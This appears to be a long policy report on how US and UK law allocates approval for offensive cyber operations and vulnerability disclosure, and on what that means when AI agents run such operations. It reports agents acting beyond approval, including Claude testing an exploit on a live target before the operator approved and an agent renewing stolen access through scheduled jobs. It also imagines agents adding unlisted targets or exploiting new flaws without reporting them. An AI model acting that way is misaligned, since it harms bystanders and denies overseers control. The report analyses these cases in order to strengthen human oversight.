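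Under American law, who must authorise a secret operation abroad depends partly on whether it counts as military activity or covert action. Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for military cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized". It covers operations outside areas of hostilities, including secret ones. Its definition of clandestine operations refers to authorisation by the president or the Secretary, but does not require either of them to pick individual machines.

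Congress strengthened this law in 2018 by classing clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which the law on covert action exempts. Until then, lawyers could argue about whether a secret military operation on a server in Germany, for example, was a covert action that needed the president's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* notes that Congress has also authorised the Pentagon to engage state adversaries and Mexican criminal organisations in cyberspace.

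Under section 395, the Secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Broadly, this means an operation outside acknowledged hostilities with at least a medium risk of collateral effects, lost intelligence, political retaliation or unwanted detection, though the Secretary can add other operations. Section 396 requires similar notice after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, and quarterly reports on the legal reviews of such weapons. Both sections exempt covert action.

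Neither gives Congress a veto, but both make it harder to let an agent extend an operation unnoticed. Suppose planners rate the collateral risk of an operation as low, and the agent then adds a server shared with a payments company. The operation may now require notice to Congress, but nobody will know to send it unless the agent reports the addition as a change in risk. Destructive code that an agent writes during an operation raises a similar problem under section 396, because lawyers may have reviewed a different version or none.

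Section 503 of the National Security Act governs covert action, meaning activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Its exceptions include intelligence gathering and traditional military activity. The president must determine, in a written finding, that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but staff must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It must name the agencies that take a significant part and state whether outsiders will be involved. The intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases a few congressional leaders, normally learn of the finding before the action starts, and must also hear about significant changes.

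So the president must personally decide to approve a covert cyber operation, but can meet the statute's requirements without knowing which computer it will damage. "Disrupt this country's missile programme" could be specific enough for a finding, and would leave almost every other decision to whoever carries out the operation.

### Target development and lists of protected objects

Most of the detail on how American targets are approved comes from military doctrine, mainly Joint Publication 3-60, on targeting, and Joint Publication 3-12, on cyberspace operations. The Congressional Research Service says offensive cyber operations are authorised like operations in the physical domains, and Cyber Command used the general military method for choosing targets in Glowing Symphony.

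In target development, analysts first describe what a possible target is, what it does for the enemy and what damaging it would achieve. *Vetting* then checks whether the intelligence is accurate, and *validation* checks whether attacking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A hospital's server fails validation even if the intelligence about it is accurate. Targets that pass both checks go on a list, and the commander, or an officer the commander has authorized, decides which to attack.

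Two other lists limit that choice. The no-strike list contains protected objects such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. The restricted target list contains valid targets that the force may attack only under certain conditions, for example because an intelligence agency is using them. Planners also estimate the likely harm to everything around the target, which in cyber operations they call a collateral effects estimate. (The legal rules on how much civilian harm is acceptable come up with the attacks on Ukraine's power grid.)

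These methods suit buildings better than servers. A hospital stays at its address, but its records may quickly move to another company's data centre, and a no-strike list that gives the old location then no longer protects them. Joint Publication 3-12 deals with part of this problem by dividing cyberspace into three layers: the physical equipment, the logical network of addresses and services, and the "cyber-persona", an online identity such as an account. Glowing Symphony's wall chart combined layers by grouping addresses and accounts under a person.

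In slides published by the National Security Archive (2019), Cyber Command's own targeting staff called the standard targeting cycle "optimized for lethal effects" and therefore less suited to temporary ones. They wanted to keep it for cyber operations comparable to the use of weapons and drop it for some others. They also mentioned discussions about adding "networks" to the standard categories of target, which were facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. The outcome of those discussions isn't known. If a commander can approve a whole network as a target, it becomes easier to argue that the approval covers servers added to it later.

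Harm to bystanders is only one reason for requiring approval. Cyber Command appears to have estimated that Glowing Symphony would have no collateral effects, but the operation still required approval. The censors blacked out the level of that approval and the reason for it.

| Rule | Whose decision | How specific it must be |
|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 (2012) | The president, if significant consequences are likely | The operation, with reasonable efforts to identify owners, locations and people affected |
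| NSPM-13 (2018) | The Secretary of Defense, under delegated authority | Classified |
| August 2026 memorandum | Directors of the programme for private companies | Each operations package; its permitted breadth is not public |
| Section 394 | The president or the Secretary for clandestine operations | An operation or plan, with no need to name machines |
| Sections 395 and 396 | No prior approval; the Secretary notifies Congress | A sensitive operation or the use of a weapon |
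| Covert action finding | The president | Purpose, agencies involved and any use of outsiders |
| Joint targeting doctrine | The commander or a delegated officer | Each target, its function and the likely collateral effects |

When the rules require a more senior official to decide, they tend to require less technical detail. This is reasonable, because a president should decide whether to risk a dispute with Germany. In the American system, lower-ranking analysts and officers consider individual servers, and this is the part of the work an AI agent is most likely to take over.

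### A server that nobody had listed

Suppose an agent had been running Glowing Symphony and, in the operation's second week, had found a server that was distributing ISIS videos but was not on any list. Could it have deleted the videos under the original approval?

The practice of 2016 suggests that a newly found server could not be attacked without its own approval. Cyber Command measured its success partly by whether it had hit only approved target elements, which did not include new servers. The teams came across unplanned targets, or at least prepared for them. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) quotes a proposal to pass information about "aim points of opportunity" to allies so that they could act. The papers do not show whether anyone did this, but the proposal would make little sense if the Americans had thought they were free to hit whatever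 they found.

In its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, U.S. Cyber Command complained that the deconfliction process held up military commands that wanted its help against targets they had already vetted, validated and formally designated. Cyber Command wanted to speed up approval by removing this second round of checks. That change would not have helped with a server that had never been through the first round.

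General targeting doctrine has a procedure for targets that turn up too late for the normal cycle, including ones nobody expected. It compresses the checks into minutes or hours if necessary, but someone still has to confirm what the target is, review the restrictions and get a decision from an officer with authority over the target.

A good deal depends on what is new about the server:

1. **A listed server gets a new internet address.** The machine, its owner, its country and its other customers are the same. The original approval should cover it, provided that a person has said in advance what evidence is enough to prove it is the same machine. Matching the address alone would be dangerous, because the old address may now belong to somebody else.
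2. **An approved ISIS account moves to a host in another country.** The person using it is still a target. But there are new neighbours on the machine and another government that may need to hear about the attack. In 2016 officials argued for weeks over exactly this kind of difference.
3. **An unknown server holds ISIS videos.** It may belong to ISIS. It may also belong to one of the research groups that collect its propaganda, or to an intelligence service using it as bait. The agent has found a candidate for target development.
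4. **The order approves a class.** It might allow the agent to delete videos from any server that three named accounts control, in five listed countries, for 30 days, if no other customer uses the machine. A new server could then be covered from the moment it appeared.

The fourth case is the strongest argument for letting an agent continue, and PPD-20's wording is more compatible with it than the practice of 2016 was. The directive's exception for military action required coordination on targets, areas, effects and risks, which could describe a class of servers. It also called for policy decisions broad enough to guide "future proposals with the same operational and risk parameters". Somebody must still accept each proposal, so the phrase supports quicker approval better than automatic approval. NSPM-13 may allow more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Do the Trump Administration's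 Changes to PPD-20 Mean* recommended standing rules of engagement for Cyber Command, so that agencies could raise their concerns in advance and operators would lose less time later.

Such an order works only if the agent can tell whether its conditions are met. It may be able to determine who controls an account and which country a machine is in, though hosting companies sometimes make the location hard to establish. It can't tell from the server whether the CIA is reading the same account. The agencies could give it a list to check, but they might not want their most sensitive sources on a list that attack software can access. An automatic reply of "stop and ask" would reveal less than one that gave a reason, but the operators would still learn that some agency had an interest in the server.

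Classified rules may already deal with this. On the public evidence, an American agent that found an unlisted server should treat it as outside the approval unless a human had approved a class of targets that clearly included it. Meanwhile, the agent could gather the information reviewers will ask for, such as who owns the server, which country it is in and which other customers use it. If that required breaking into the server, the agent would need authority to collect intelligence there, because permission to delete videos somewhere else does not cover it.

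## The American review of software flaws and the choice of exploit

An officer who has approved a server as a target still has to decide how an agent may get into it. That decision needs more than technical judgment, because using a secret flaw risks revealing it to the target, and keeping it for later use leaves everyone with the same software exposed, including the government's own hospitals and banks.

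The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows. Former employees told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that early versions sometimes crashed the target, which led to the nickname EternalBluescreen. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, criminal software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

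The NSA lost EternalBlue through a leak, so WannaCry shows the danger of keeping a flaw secret for years (and of slow patching) more than the danger of using one. A less famous case illustrates the danger of use. In 2019 the security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had been using its own versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec suggested that the group had rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an American attack.

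### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or withhold it. The "equities" are different agencies' interests in the decision. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the process dates from 2010, but the government kept it secret until 2014 and agencies failed to follow it for the first few years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it had then, and did so internally.

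In November 2017, the White House responded to demands for openness by publishing a new charter for reviewing software flaws. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links those demands to the Shadow Brokers. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies when the government "obtains knowledge of newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities". A flaw is publicly known if the product's maker is aware of it or if someone has published it. The charter doesn't cover badly configured machines or products designed without security. An agency that finds a qualifying flaw must notify the secretariat, which the NSA runs, "as soon as is practicable". The agency must describe the flaw, list the affected products and recommend either disclosing the flaw or restricting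 knowledge of it.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense. Agencies that want to use a flaw must argue with departments that worry about banks and power stations, but nobody on the board comes from outside government.

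The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies about a flaw, and they have five business days to object. If one objects, experts from the agencies involved discuss the case within seven more. Cases they cannot settle go to the board, which normally meets once a month and votes if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through National Security Council committees like those that changed the plan for Glowing Symphony. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the agency should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. The board reviews restricted flaws again every year.

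The members consider how widely people use the product, what an intruder could do with the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and whether customers would install a fix. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or police work, and consider whether another method would work as well. They also consider how companies and foreign governments would react to learning that Washington had known. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging the risk, and that even Microsoft struggles to find out which other products contain its code.

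The board has options between disclosing a flaw and restricting it. It can warn selected organisations, or let agencies keep the flaw but limit how they use it. Under the second option, the board can set approved limits for an exploit before any particular operation begins.

The charter has exceptions for agreements with partners, such as a seller's non-disclosure agreement, and for "sensitive operations". A classified annex gives the details. An agency must still report flaws covered by these exceptions to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many there are.

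### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own procedure in 2018. In *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, the agency and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find. Tech Monitor describes a technical panel drawn from across the intelligence services, an Equity Board usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, and an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive, who receives the cases the board passes up. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, every decision is reviewed within twelve months.

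The British test resembles the American one. IPCO's *The Equities Process* says GCHQ looks for "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in keeping a flaw. The main difference is in who decides and who checks. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from a group of technology companies, objected that the people deciding came almost entirely from the intelligence community. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought it helped that the NCSC was part of GCHQ. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC were separate, the spies would still look for flaws and the defenders would have less say in what happened to those flaws.

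In Britain, the process has an outside overseer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who also oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers. The commissioner began overseeing the equities process at GCHQ's request, and regulations made this a statutory function in December 2022. The American process has no comparable overseer, though Congress receives reports.

### The American process in 2025 and 2026

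Those reports are the only part of the VEP that Congress has written into law. An administration can change the rest if it notifies the intelligence committees. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. No such reversal has been publicly confirmed, but one could have been made in secret.

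Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including 29 new submissions and 10 reconsidered from earlier years. It doesn't say how many flaws the government kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 were ever fixed.

A process on this scale may not cope with the flaws AI finds. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly public disclosures of flaws doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese-speaking operators were already using agents to search for unknown flaws. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the American process must change because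 of the coming flood of AI-found flaws.

The government has also set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity alongside this review. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to form it with the help of industry, working with the NSA among others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. It is not publicly known whether an agency would send the clearinghouse a flaw found during a secret operation.

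### A flaw found in the middle of an operation

In September 2026 AI agents found an unknown flaw during an intrusion and used it at once. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes how an operator gave the addresses of machines at East Asian universities to Cairn, an open-source framework for running hacking agents, and instructed it to break in. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) One attempt failed after 16 hours and 148 actions, including an attack through Log4Shell, a well-known flaw. Another tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords. The agents got in only through an unreported flaw in MONAI Label, a server that researchers use to label medical scans.

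*Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents took about 11 minutes to map the application and start writing files to the server. Amazon's investigators linked the operator to China with moderate confidence but did not establish that a government was involved. If an American military AI agent had found the same flaw, an undisputed review under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) would have taken up to six business days. A disputed case would have taken up to 13 business days to reach the Equities Review Board.

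The charter requires an agency to report a flaw once it knows of it, so the duty normally arises before first use. But the deadline is only "as soon as is practicable", and the public text doesn't require the agency to report before using the flaw or to wait for the board's answer. An agency could apparently use a flaw and submit it later the same day. The charter requires agencies to review what happens to the flaw, on the evident assumption that people will do the reviewing, but it doesn't require a person to choose the exploit.

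Using an agent makes it less certain when the duty to notify begins. The duty starts when an agency "determines" that a flaw qualifies, and arguably nobody has determined anything if the agent exploits the flaw before anyone reads its log. The flaw may have been in use for a day by the time someone reads the log, or nobody may open it because there are hundreds of others. A unit that wants to comply therefore has to make the agent report a possible new flaw as soon as it finds one. This shouldn't cause much delay, because the agent can draft the technical part of the submission.

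### What an officer can settle in advance

The easiest limit to set is a list of permitted exploits. An officer can let the agent use any publicly known flaw and named secret flaws that the board has already reviewed. The agent can usually check whether a flaw is on the list, but it may have trouble telling whether a flaw it has just discovered is new. Amazon searched for fixes, advisories and earlier mentions before it concluded that the MONAI Label flaw was unknown. A sensible rule would treat a flaw as new if a search like this finds no match.

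Limits on crashes are harder to write because the danger depends on the machine. An exploit that occasionally crashes its target may be acceptable on a web server but intolerable on a computer that monitors patients. An officer could set a permitted failure rate for each kind of machine and require a test on a copy first. Using a copy would also avoid what happened in GTG-1002's campaign, where Claude tested an exploit on the target itself before the operator had approved anything. With open-source software such as MONAI Label, an agent could install its own copy for the test. A test will not reveal everything, since the real server may be running something that the copy isn't.

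The risk of exposing an exploit depends on who is watching the target and how valuable the exploit is. A unit could rank its exploits, reserve the best for a few named targets, and let the agent use the less valuable ones freely. A newly found flaw has no rank because nobody has checked who else runs the software or whether the NSA is using the same flaw somewhere more important. Dotterrer and colleagues found no benchmark for this kind of judgment, so there is little evidence that an agent could rank the flaw itself.

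The operator can also expose a flaw when the target has noticed nothing. Amazon discovered the MONAI Label case because the operator had left Cairn's control panel on the internet without a password. The software's maintainers merged a correction into the source code in October, but in late November users still had no fixed version to install. By then the flaw was on the American government's list of those its agencies must patch (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*), and the universities' peers had learned of the danger before they could install a fix.

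### Delegating the choice or asking a person each time

The case for delegation is good where someone has already reviewed the exploit. An officer who has approved the target, the exploit and the acceptable risk of a crash has little to add when the agent reaches the eleventh machine of the same kind. Speed matters too, since a flaw may be usable only until the target installs its next update. (The Dutch have wrestled with a similar problem in their review of technical risks.)

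One could extend this to new flaws. The agent did not create the flaw, and outsiders were already exposed to it. The decision to keep the flaw secret is what harms them, and the board will make that decision whether or not the agent has used the flaw. On this view, a pause before first use protects the operation's secrets but does little for anyone else.

But first use can affect the board's decision. If the target captures the exploit, other people may soon have it, and the board can no longer count on the flaw staying secret. Use also gives the agency a reason to argue against disclosure, because a fix may prompt the target to search its old records for signs of the intrusion. A 2017 RAND study that Zero Day cites found that the flaws in one collection generally survived for seven years or more, but a flaw that one agent found in minutes may not stay secret for nearly as long when anyone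 can download Cairn and run it on the same software.

So the stronger position is that a person should approve the first use of a new flaw in software that outsiders also run. The charter does not require this, but it is prudent. Waiting a month for the board would make many operations pointless, so the person could be an officer with quick access to someone who knows the government's other operations. Later uses could run within limits that the officer or the board sets. There is often time to set them, as in the Cairn case, where the operator himself gave the agents their connection to the second university's network in a later session.

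Asking a person every time would add little after that, unless the circumstances change. An officer could also reasonably approve some kinds of new flaw unseen, such as flaws in software that the enemy's army wrote for itself and nobody else uses. The ordering software in the invented operation is not of this kind, because thousands of other firms run it. If an American unit were running that operation, the agent should stop and report the flaw. An officer with authority over that route could still let the agent into the supplier's network within the hour. The unit would then have to submit the flaw to the VEP, unless a classified exception applied, and the board would have to decide whether those thousands of firms should get a fix.

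## British hacking warrants and what the person carrying them out may decide

A British intelligence agency that wants to break into a computer for information usually needs a warrant describing what it may enter. British law calls this hacking "equipment interference". The main rules are in Part 5 of the UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), and the UK government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply them. These rules are more explicit than the American ones about who must decide what. In 2021 the High Court ruled on how much of the choice of target a minister may leave to the person who carries out a warrant.

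Under section 13, an intelligence agency must have a warrant if the hacking would otherwise be a computer crime and has a connection to the British Islands. Carrying out part of the activity in Britain is enough to establish that connection, so an officer there who installs spying software on a phone on another continent needs a warrant.

### The minister and the judge

The head of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, or an official acting for them, applies for a hacking warrant under section 102. The Chief of Defence Intelligence applies under section 104. A Secretary of State, meaning a senior cabinet minister, decides whether the hacking is necessary, for example for national security, and whether it is proportionate to what the agency hopes to learn. Under section 2, the minister must also consider whether less intrusive means would work and the public interest in keeping telecommunications systems secure.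 Police chiefs issue their own warrants under section 106.

The minister must make this decision personally. If the minister is travelling, a senior official may sign the warrant, but only after explaining the case and getting the minister's express authorisation. An official who explains it by phone must keep a written record of the conversation.

The minister's decision then needs approval under section 108 from a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) calls this the "double lock". The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality rather than deciding the case afresh. The review must apply the principles a court uses when it reviews a government decision, with enough care to protect privacy. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory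 Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, to look again, but there is no further appeal.

Both the minister and the judge work from an application written by the agency that wants to do the hacking. GTG-1002's reviewers similarly relied on Claude's reports. The British code tries to correct for this reliance by requiring more than one official in the agency to check the application, which must include information that weakens the case for a warrant. The commissioner can also demand more information.

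In an urgent case the minister must still decide whether to issue the warrant, but can issue it before a judicial commissioner has approved it. The commissioner must review it within three working days after the day of issue, and under section 116 it lapses after five working days unless the minister renews it. If the commissioner refuses approval, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it collected.

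Section 111 adds a third approver, the prime minister, when the purpose is to obtain the communications of a member of a British legislature. An amending act of 2024 lets the prime minister designate up to five Secretaries of State to stand in for urgent cases if the prime minister is incapacitated or has no secure line. The code requires each of them to have been briefed on how warrants work, and a minister who is deciding on a warrant can't also stand in for the prime minister on the same one. The briefing is a modest requirement, but it addresses whether the approver understands the decision, which most rules on approval don't address.

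### How specific a warrant has to be

Section 101 lists eight subjects that a targeted warrant may have, from the equipment of one person to any equipment used for a particular activity. Section 115 sets out the details a warrant must include for each subject, and requires it to describe the type of equipment and the conduct it authorises.

The narrowest warrants concern one person, one organisation or one place. A warrant against a company may cover the computers its employees use without naming the employees. *Thematic* warrants cover equipment with something in common, such as its use by a group with a shared purpose or its relevance to a single investigation. They must name or describe as many of the people, organisations or places as is "reasonably practicable". *Bulk* warrants, in Part 6 of the act, are for cases where the agency can't yet identify the equipment it is interested in.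 Only the intelligence agencies can get one, its main purpose must be to obtain information from overseas, and national security must be among the grounds.

| Warrant | What it describes | What happens when a new device turns up |
|---|---|---|
| One person, organisation or place | That person, organisation or place, and the type of equipment | Another person's device needs a new warrant |
| Thematic, with names | The group or investigation, and the people in it | Someone with authority must add the new person |
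| Thematic, with a general description | The group, activity or investigation | The warrant covers the device if it fits the description |
| Bulk | The authorised conduct and the purposes for examining the data | The warrant can cover the device, but staff must justify examining its data |

The difference between the two thematic rows matters most for an AI agent. In one of the code's examples, an agency is investigating three known people for human trafficking. It has to name them, and it may hack a fourth person only if the warrant is modified. In another, the agency wants to identify people who use a certain terrorist website. It can't name them in advance, so the warrant describes them by their use of the site, and the agency may hack each new visitor's equipment without asking anyone.

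Where the agency does have to modify a warrant, a person must make the decision. Section 118 requires whoever makes the modification to decide on it personally and sign it. Section 119 normally limits this to the minister or a senior official acting for the minister. In urgent cases, the head of the agency or a senior member of staff can make the modification (in the Ministry of Defence, someone of at least brigadier rank or equivalent). A designated senior official then has three working days to approve it. An agent could find the evidence for a modification and draft it, but could not make it.

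A judicial commissioner has a smaller role in changing a warrant than in approving the original. For most modifications to an intelligence agency's warrant, section 121 requires only that a commissioner be notified afterwards. A warrant approved with three names may therefore grow to ten without a commissioner approving any of the additions. The police face a stricter rule, under which a commissioner must approve additions in advance unless the need is urgent.

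A warrant also gives the agency some freedom in how to carry it out. It authorises whatever else is necessary, including interference with equipment that isn't the target, even if nobody foresaw it. The code gives the example of an officer who gets brief access to a suspect's phone but finds two. The officer may examine both to work out which is the suspect's, and must then delete anything obtained from the other.

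An agent could stretch this rule by entering twenty machines on its way to the right one and describing each as necessary. But if an agency plans to hack an associate of the target to find out where the target is, the code treats this as an intended intrusion, which the minister has to weigh separately. Once the agent in the invented operation has identified the dialysis company as the way in, the company is more like the associate than the second phone. It would be sensible for the agent to stop there and have a person decide whether the existing warrant covers the company.

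### Foreseeing what an agent will do

The minister and the judge may issue a thematic warrant only if they can foresee the intrusion well enough to assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. If they can't, a bulk warrant may be more suitable, because it has a second stage of control that limits the data that staff may examine.

Two of the code's examples, both about a terrorist cell in the Middle East, show when an agency needs a bulk warrant rather than a thematic one. In the first, all the cell's members use a piece of software to hide their identities, and nobody else uses it. The agency can collect technical data from many devices, search it for traces of the software and then read only the cell's communications, so a thematic warrant is enough. In the second, people outside the cell use the software too. Officers have to run a series of searches, each depending on what the last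 one found, to narrow the devices down to the cell's. Nobody can assess those searches when the minister signs the warrant, so it has to be a bulk warrant.

An AI agent that starts with a vague description and works out for itself who belongs to the group closely resembles the second example. The code doesn't discuss agents, but its reasoning applies to them. If the officials applying for the warrant can't tell the minister roughly which devices the agent will choose, and on what grounds, the minister lacks the information needed to issue a thematic warrant. An agency could help by testing the agent on a set of invented devices and showing the minister which ones it picked. Under the code, police chiefs should already ask whether a technique has been adequately tested for its proposed use.

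Under a bulk warrant, part of the human decision comes later, when an authorised member of staff selects material to examine. They must record why examining it is necessary for one of the warrant's purposes and why it is proportionate. To select the private communications of someone known to be in the British Islands, the agency normally needs a separate targeted warrant, which requires a new decision by a minister and approval by a judge. An agent that collected data under a bulk warrant therefore could not go on to examine it unless these requirements were met.

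### The 2021 judgment on general warrants

Before the 2016 act, GCHQ hacked computers under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows a minister to authorise specified action against "any property so specified". The campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. According to Privacy International's *Victory at the High Court against the government's use of 'general warrants'*, the government argued that a single warrant could in principle cover every mobile phone in a British city. In February 2016 the tribunal found for the government. It decided points of law on assumed facts, so it didn't examine how GCHQ had chosen any actual target.

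It took five years to overturn that ruling. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2022) recounts that the case first went to the Supreme Court, which held in 2019 that the High Court could review the tribunal's decisions. On 8 January 2021, two High Court judges, Lord Justice Bean and Mrs Justice Farbey, ruled for Privacy International.

They relied on cases from the 1760s. The government had issued a warrant for the arrest of whoever wrote, printed and published *The North Briton*, a newspaper that had insulted the king's ministers, but the warrant named no one. The officers had to work out whom to arrest, and one of the men they arrested was a printer, Dryden Leach, who had not printed the issue in question. Leach sued, and Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, held that the "magistrate ought to judge" the information against a suspect, rather than leave that to the officer.

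The High Court treated this objection to general warrants as a basic principle of English law, which Parliament can override only with clear words. It found none in section 5. If anything, the section's use of the word "specified" suggests that the minister has to specify the property. The court held that the warrant itself must make it possible to tell which property it covers. It disagreed with the tribunal, which had thought the old cases of little use in interpreting a modern statute on national security. If GCHQ's officers have to decide for themselves whose property to interfere with, they are making a decision that the statute assigns to the minister.

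A warrant's breadth is a separate problem from the discretion it gives the officer carrying it out. A warrant for every phone in a city is extremely broad, and it is hard to imagine it being proportionate, but it leaves the officer little to judge because a phone is either in the city or not. Under a warrant for "the phones of people who threaten national security", the officer might hack only six phones but would choose all six. The warrant used against Leach resembles this second kind.

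### An agent under a broadly worded warrant

Suppose a minister approves the hacking of "devices used by supporters of" a certain network, and GCHQ gives this description to an AI agent. The agent reads messages, decides who counts as a supporter and hacks their devices. Under the reasoning of the 2021 judgment, this looks worse than an officer carrying out the same warrant, because the minister still isn't choosing the targets and the choice is no longer made by a person who can explain it to a court.

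The best counterargument is that the judgment interprets section 5 of the 1994 act, while section 101 of the 2016 act expressly allows warrants for groups and activities, and so supplies the clear words that the court found missing. The campaign group Liberty challenged thematic hacking warrants in the High Court (2022), and section 101 still provides for them. The 2016 act also does not require a person to carry out the hacking. A warrant authorises its addressee, such as the head of GCHQ, to "secure" the interference, and the addressee could presumably do so with software.

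The judges of the 1760s objected to an officer acting on his own suspicions. Software that applies a fixed description doesn't form suspicions, and one can test it beforehand in a way that isn't possible with an officer. If the warrant covers devices that connected to a certain server in March, a software agent that reads the server's records and enters those devices is carrying out the minister's choice. Tim McFarland makes the same argument about the weapon that matches a type of database, and it is strong in this case.

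The case for letting an agent apply a warrant's description gets weaker as the description gets vaguer. Two people with the same records would agree on who "connected to this server in March", but not on who is a "supporter", and an agent that interprets that word is making the sort of choice that the court wanted the minister to make. Even the code's website example involves some interpretation, because a journalist or an academic may also visit a terrorist site. The 2016 act has extra safeguards for journalists' confidential material, lawyers' communications and members of legislatures. An agent that finds it has reached the device of someone in one of these groups should stop, because its warrant may lack an approval that the law requires.

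Having an officer at GCHQ approve each device the agent picks would not cure a warrant that is too general. The officer is exactly the person to whom the court said the choice should not be left. The judgment therefore supports human control of a particular kind, in which the minister settles the choice of target in the wording of the warrant, and it has much less to say about who or what then does the matching. (The Dutch, by contrast, have shifted some of their checks from before an operation to while it is running.)

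### The duty to cancel

A warrant lasts six months unless the minister renews it with a judge's approval, but it should often end earlier. Under section 125, if the minister or a senior official acting for the minister considers that a warrant is no longer necessary, or that the conduct is no longer proportionate, they "must cancel the warrant". The agency must keep its warrants under review and report when one is no longer needed. It should then stop the interference without waiting for the paperwork.

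Ending an operation can require more hacking. The code gives the example of an agency that has put software on a terrorist's device and then notices that the device no longer holds anything useful. The agency removes the software before the minister's department cancels the warrant, because the removal also needs authority. If a judge has refused to approve an urgent warrant, the agency may have to ask that judge for permission to access the device again to remove its software.

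For an agent, this means that someone must be able to call it off and that it must keep track of what it left where. GTG-20006's scheduled jobs, which kept renewing stolen access automatically, would be hard to reconcile with the British duty unless someone regularly checked whether the access was still needed. An agent on a network with no outside connection is an even harder case. The law requires only "reasonably practicable" steps to stop it, but a minister who knows beforehand that nobody can recall the agent should consider that when deciding whether the operation is proportionate.

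### Operations for effect and the National Cyber Force

All these rules concern hacking for information. In the code's example, an agency needs an equipment interference warrant to hack a security camera system and copy footage of a suspect. It doesn't need one to hack the same system and switch a camera off, even if it picks up some footage in the process. But it does need authority under another law, which for an intelligence agency is normally the 1994 act.

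Section 5 of that act covers interference with property. Section 7 lets a minister authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's functions and that their nature and likely consequences will be reasonable. A section 7 authorisation can cover a single act, a described class of acts, or whatever the agency does in the course of a described operation. That wording is much broader than "property so specified", so the 2021 judgment doesn't easily apply to section 7.

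Neither section requires a judge's approval in advance. When an agency combines a section 5 warrant with one for equipment interference, the Judicial Commissioner considers only the equipment interference part under the code. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can review the rest later. GCHQ therefore needs approval from both a minister and a judge to copy files from a server, but only from the minister to disable it. If an agent has entered a server to read it, shutting it down would fall under a different legal regime, so the agent must not do so unless the minister has already authorised it.

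If the invented operation were British and ran under section 7, a broadly drafted authorisation might well cover the route through the dialysis company. It is less likely to cover shutting down the company's own systems, because the minister had to be satisfied that the likely consequences were reasonable, and nobody had mentioned hospitals. The agent's discovery changes the facts on which the minister decided, so the decision should go back to the minister.

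Britain's National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run together, carries out operations of this kind. In April 2023 it published its principles in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, committing itself to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability means that operations follow domestic and international law, that ministers approve them, and that judges and Parliament oversee them. According to Lawfare, the force also committed itself to structured planning. These commitments establish who answers for an operation, but they don't divide the decisions within it between people and software.

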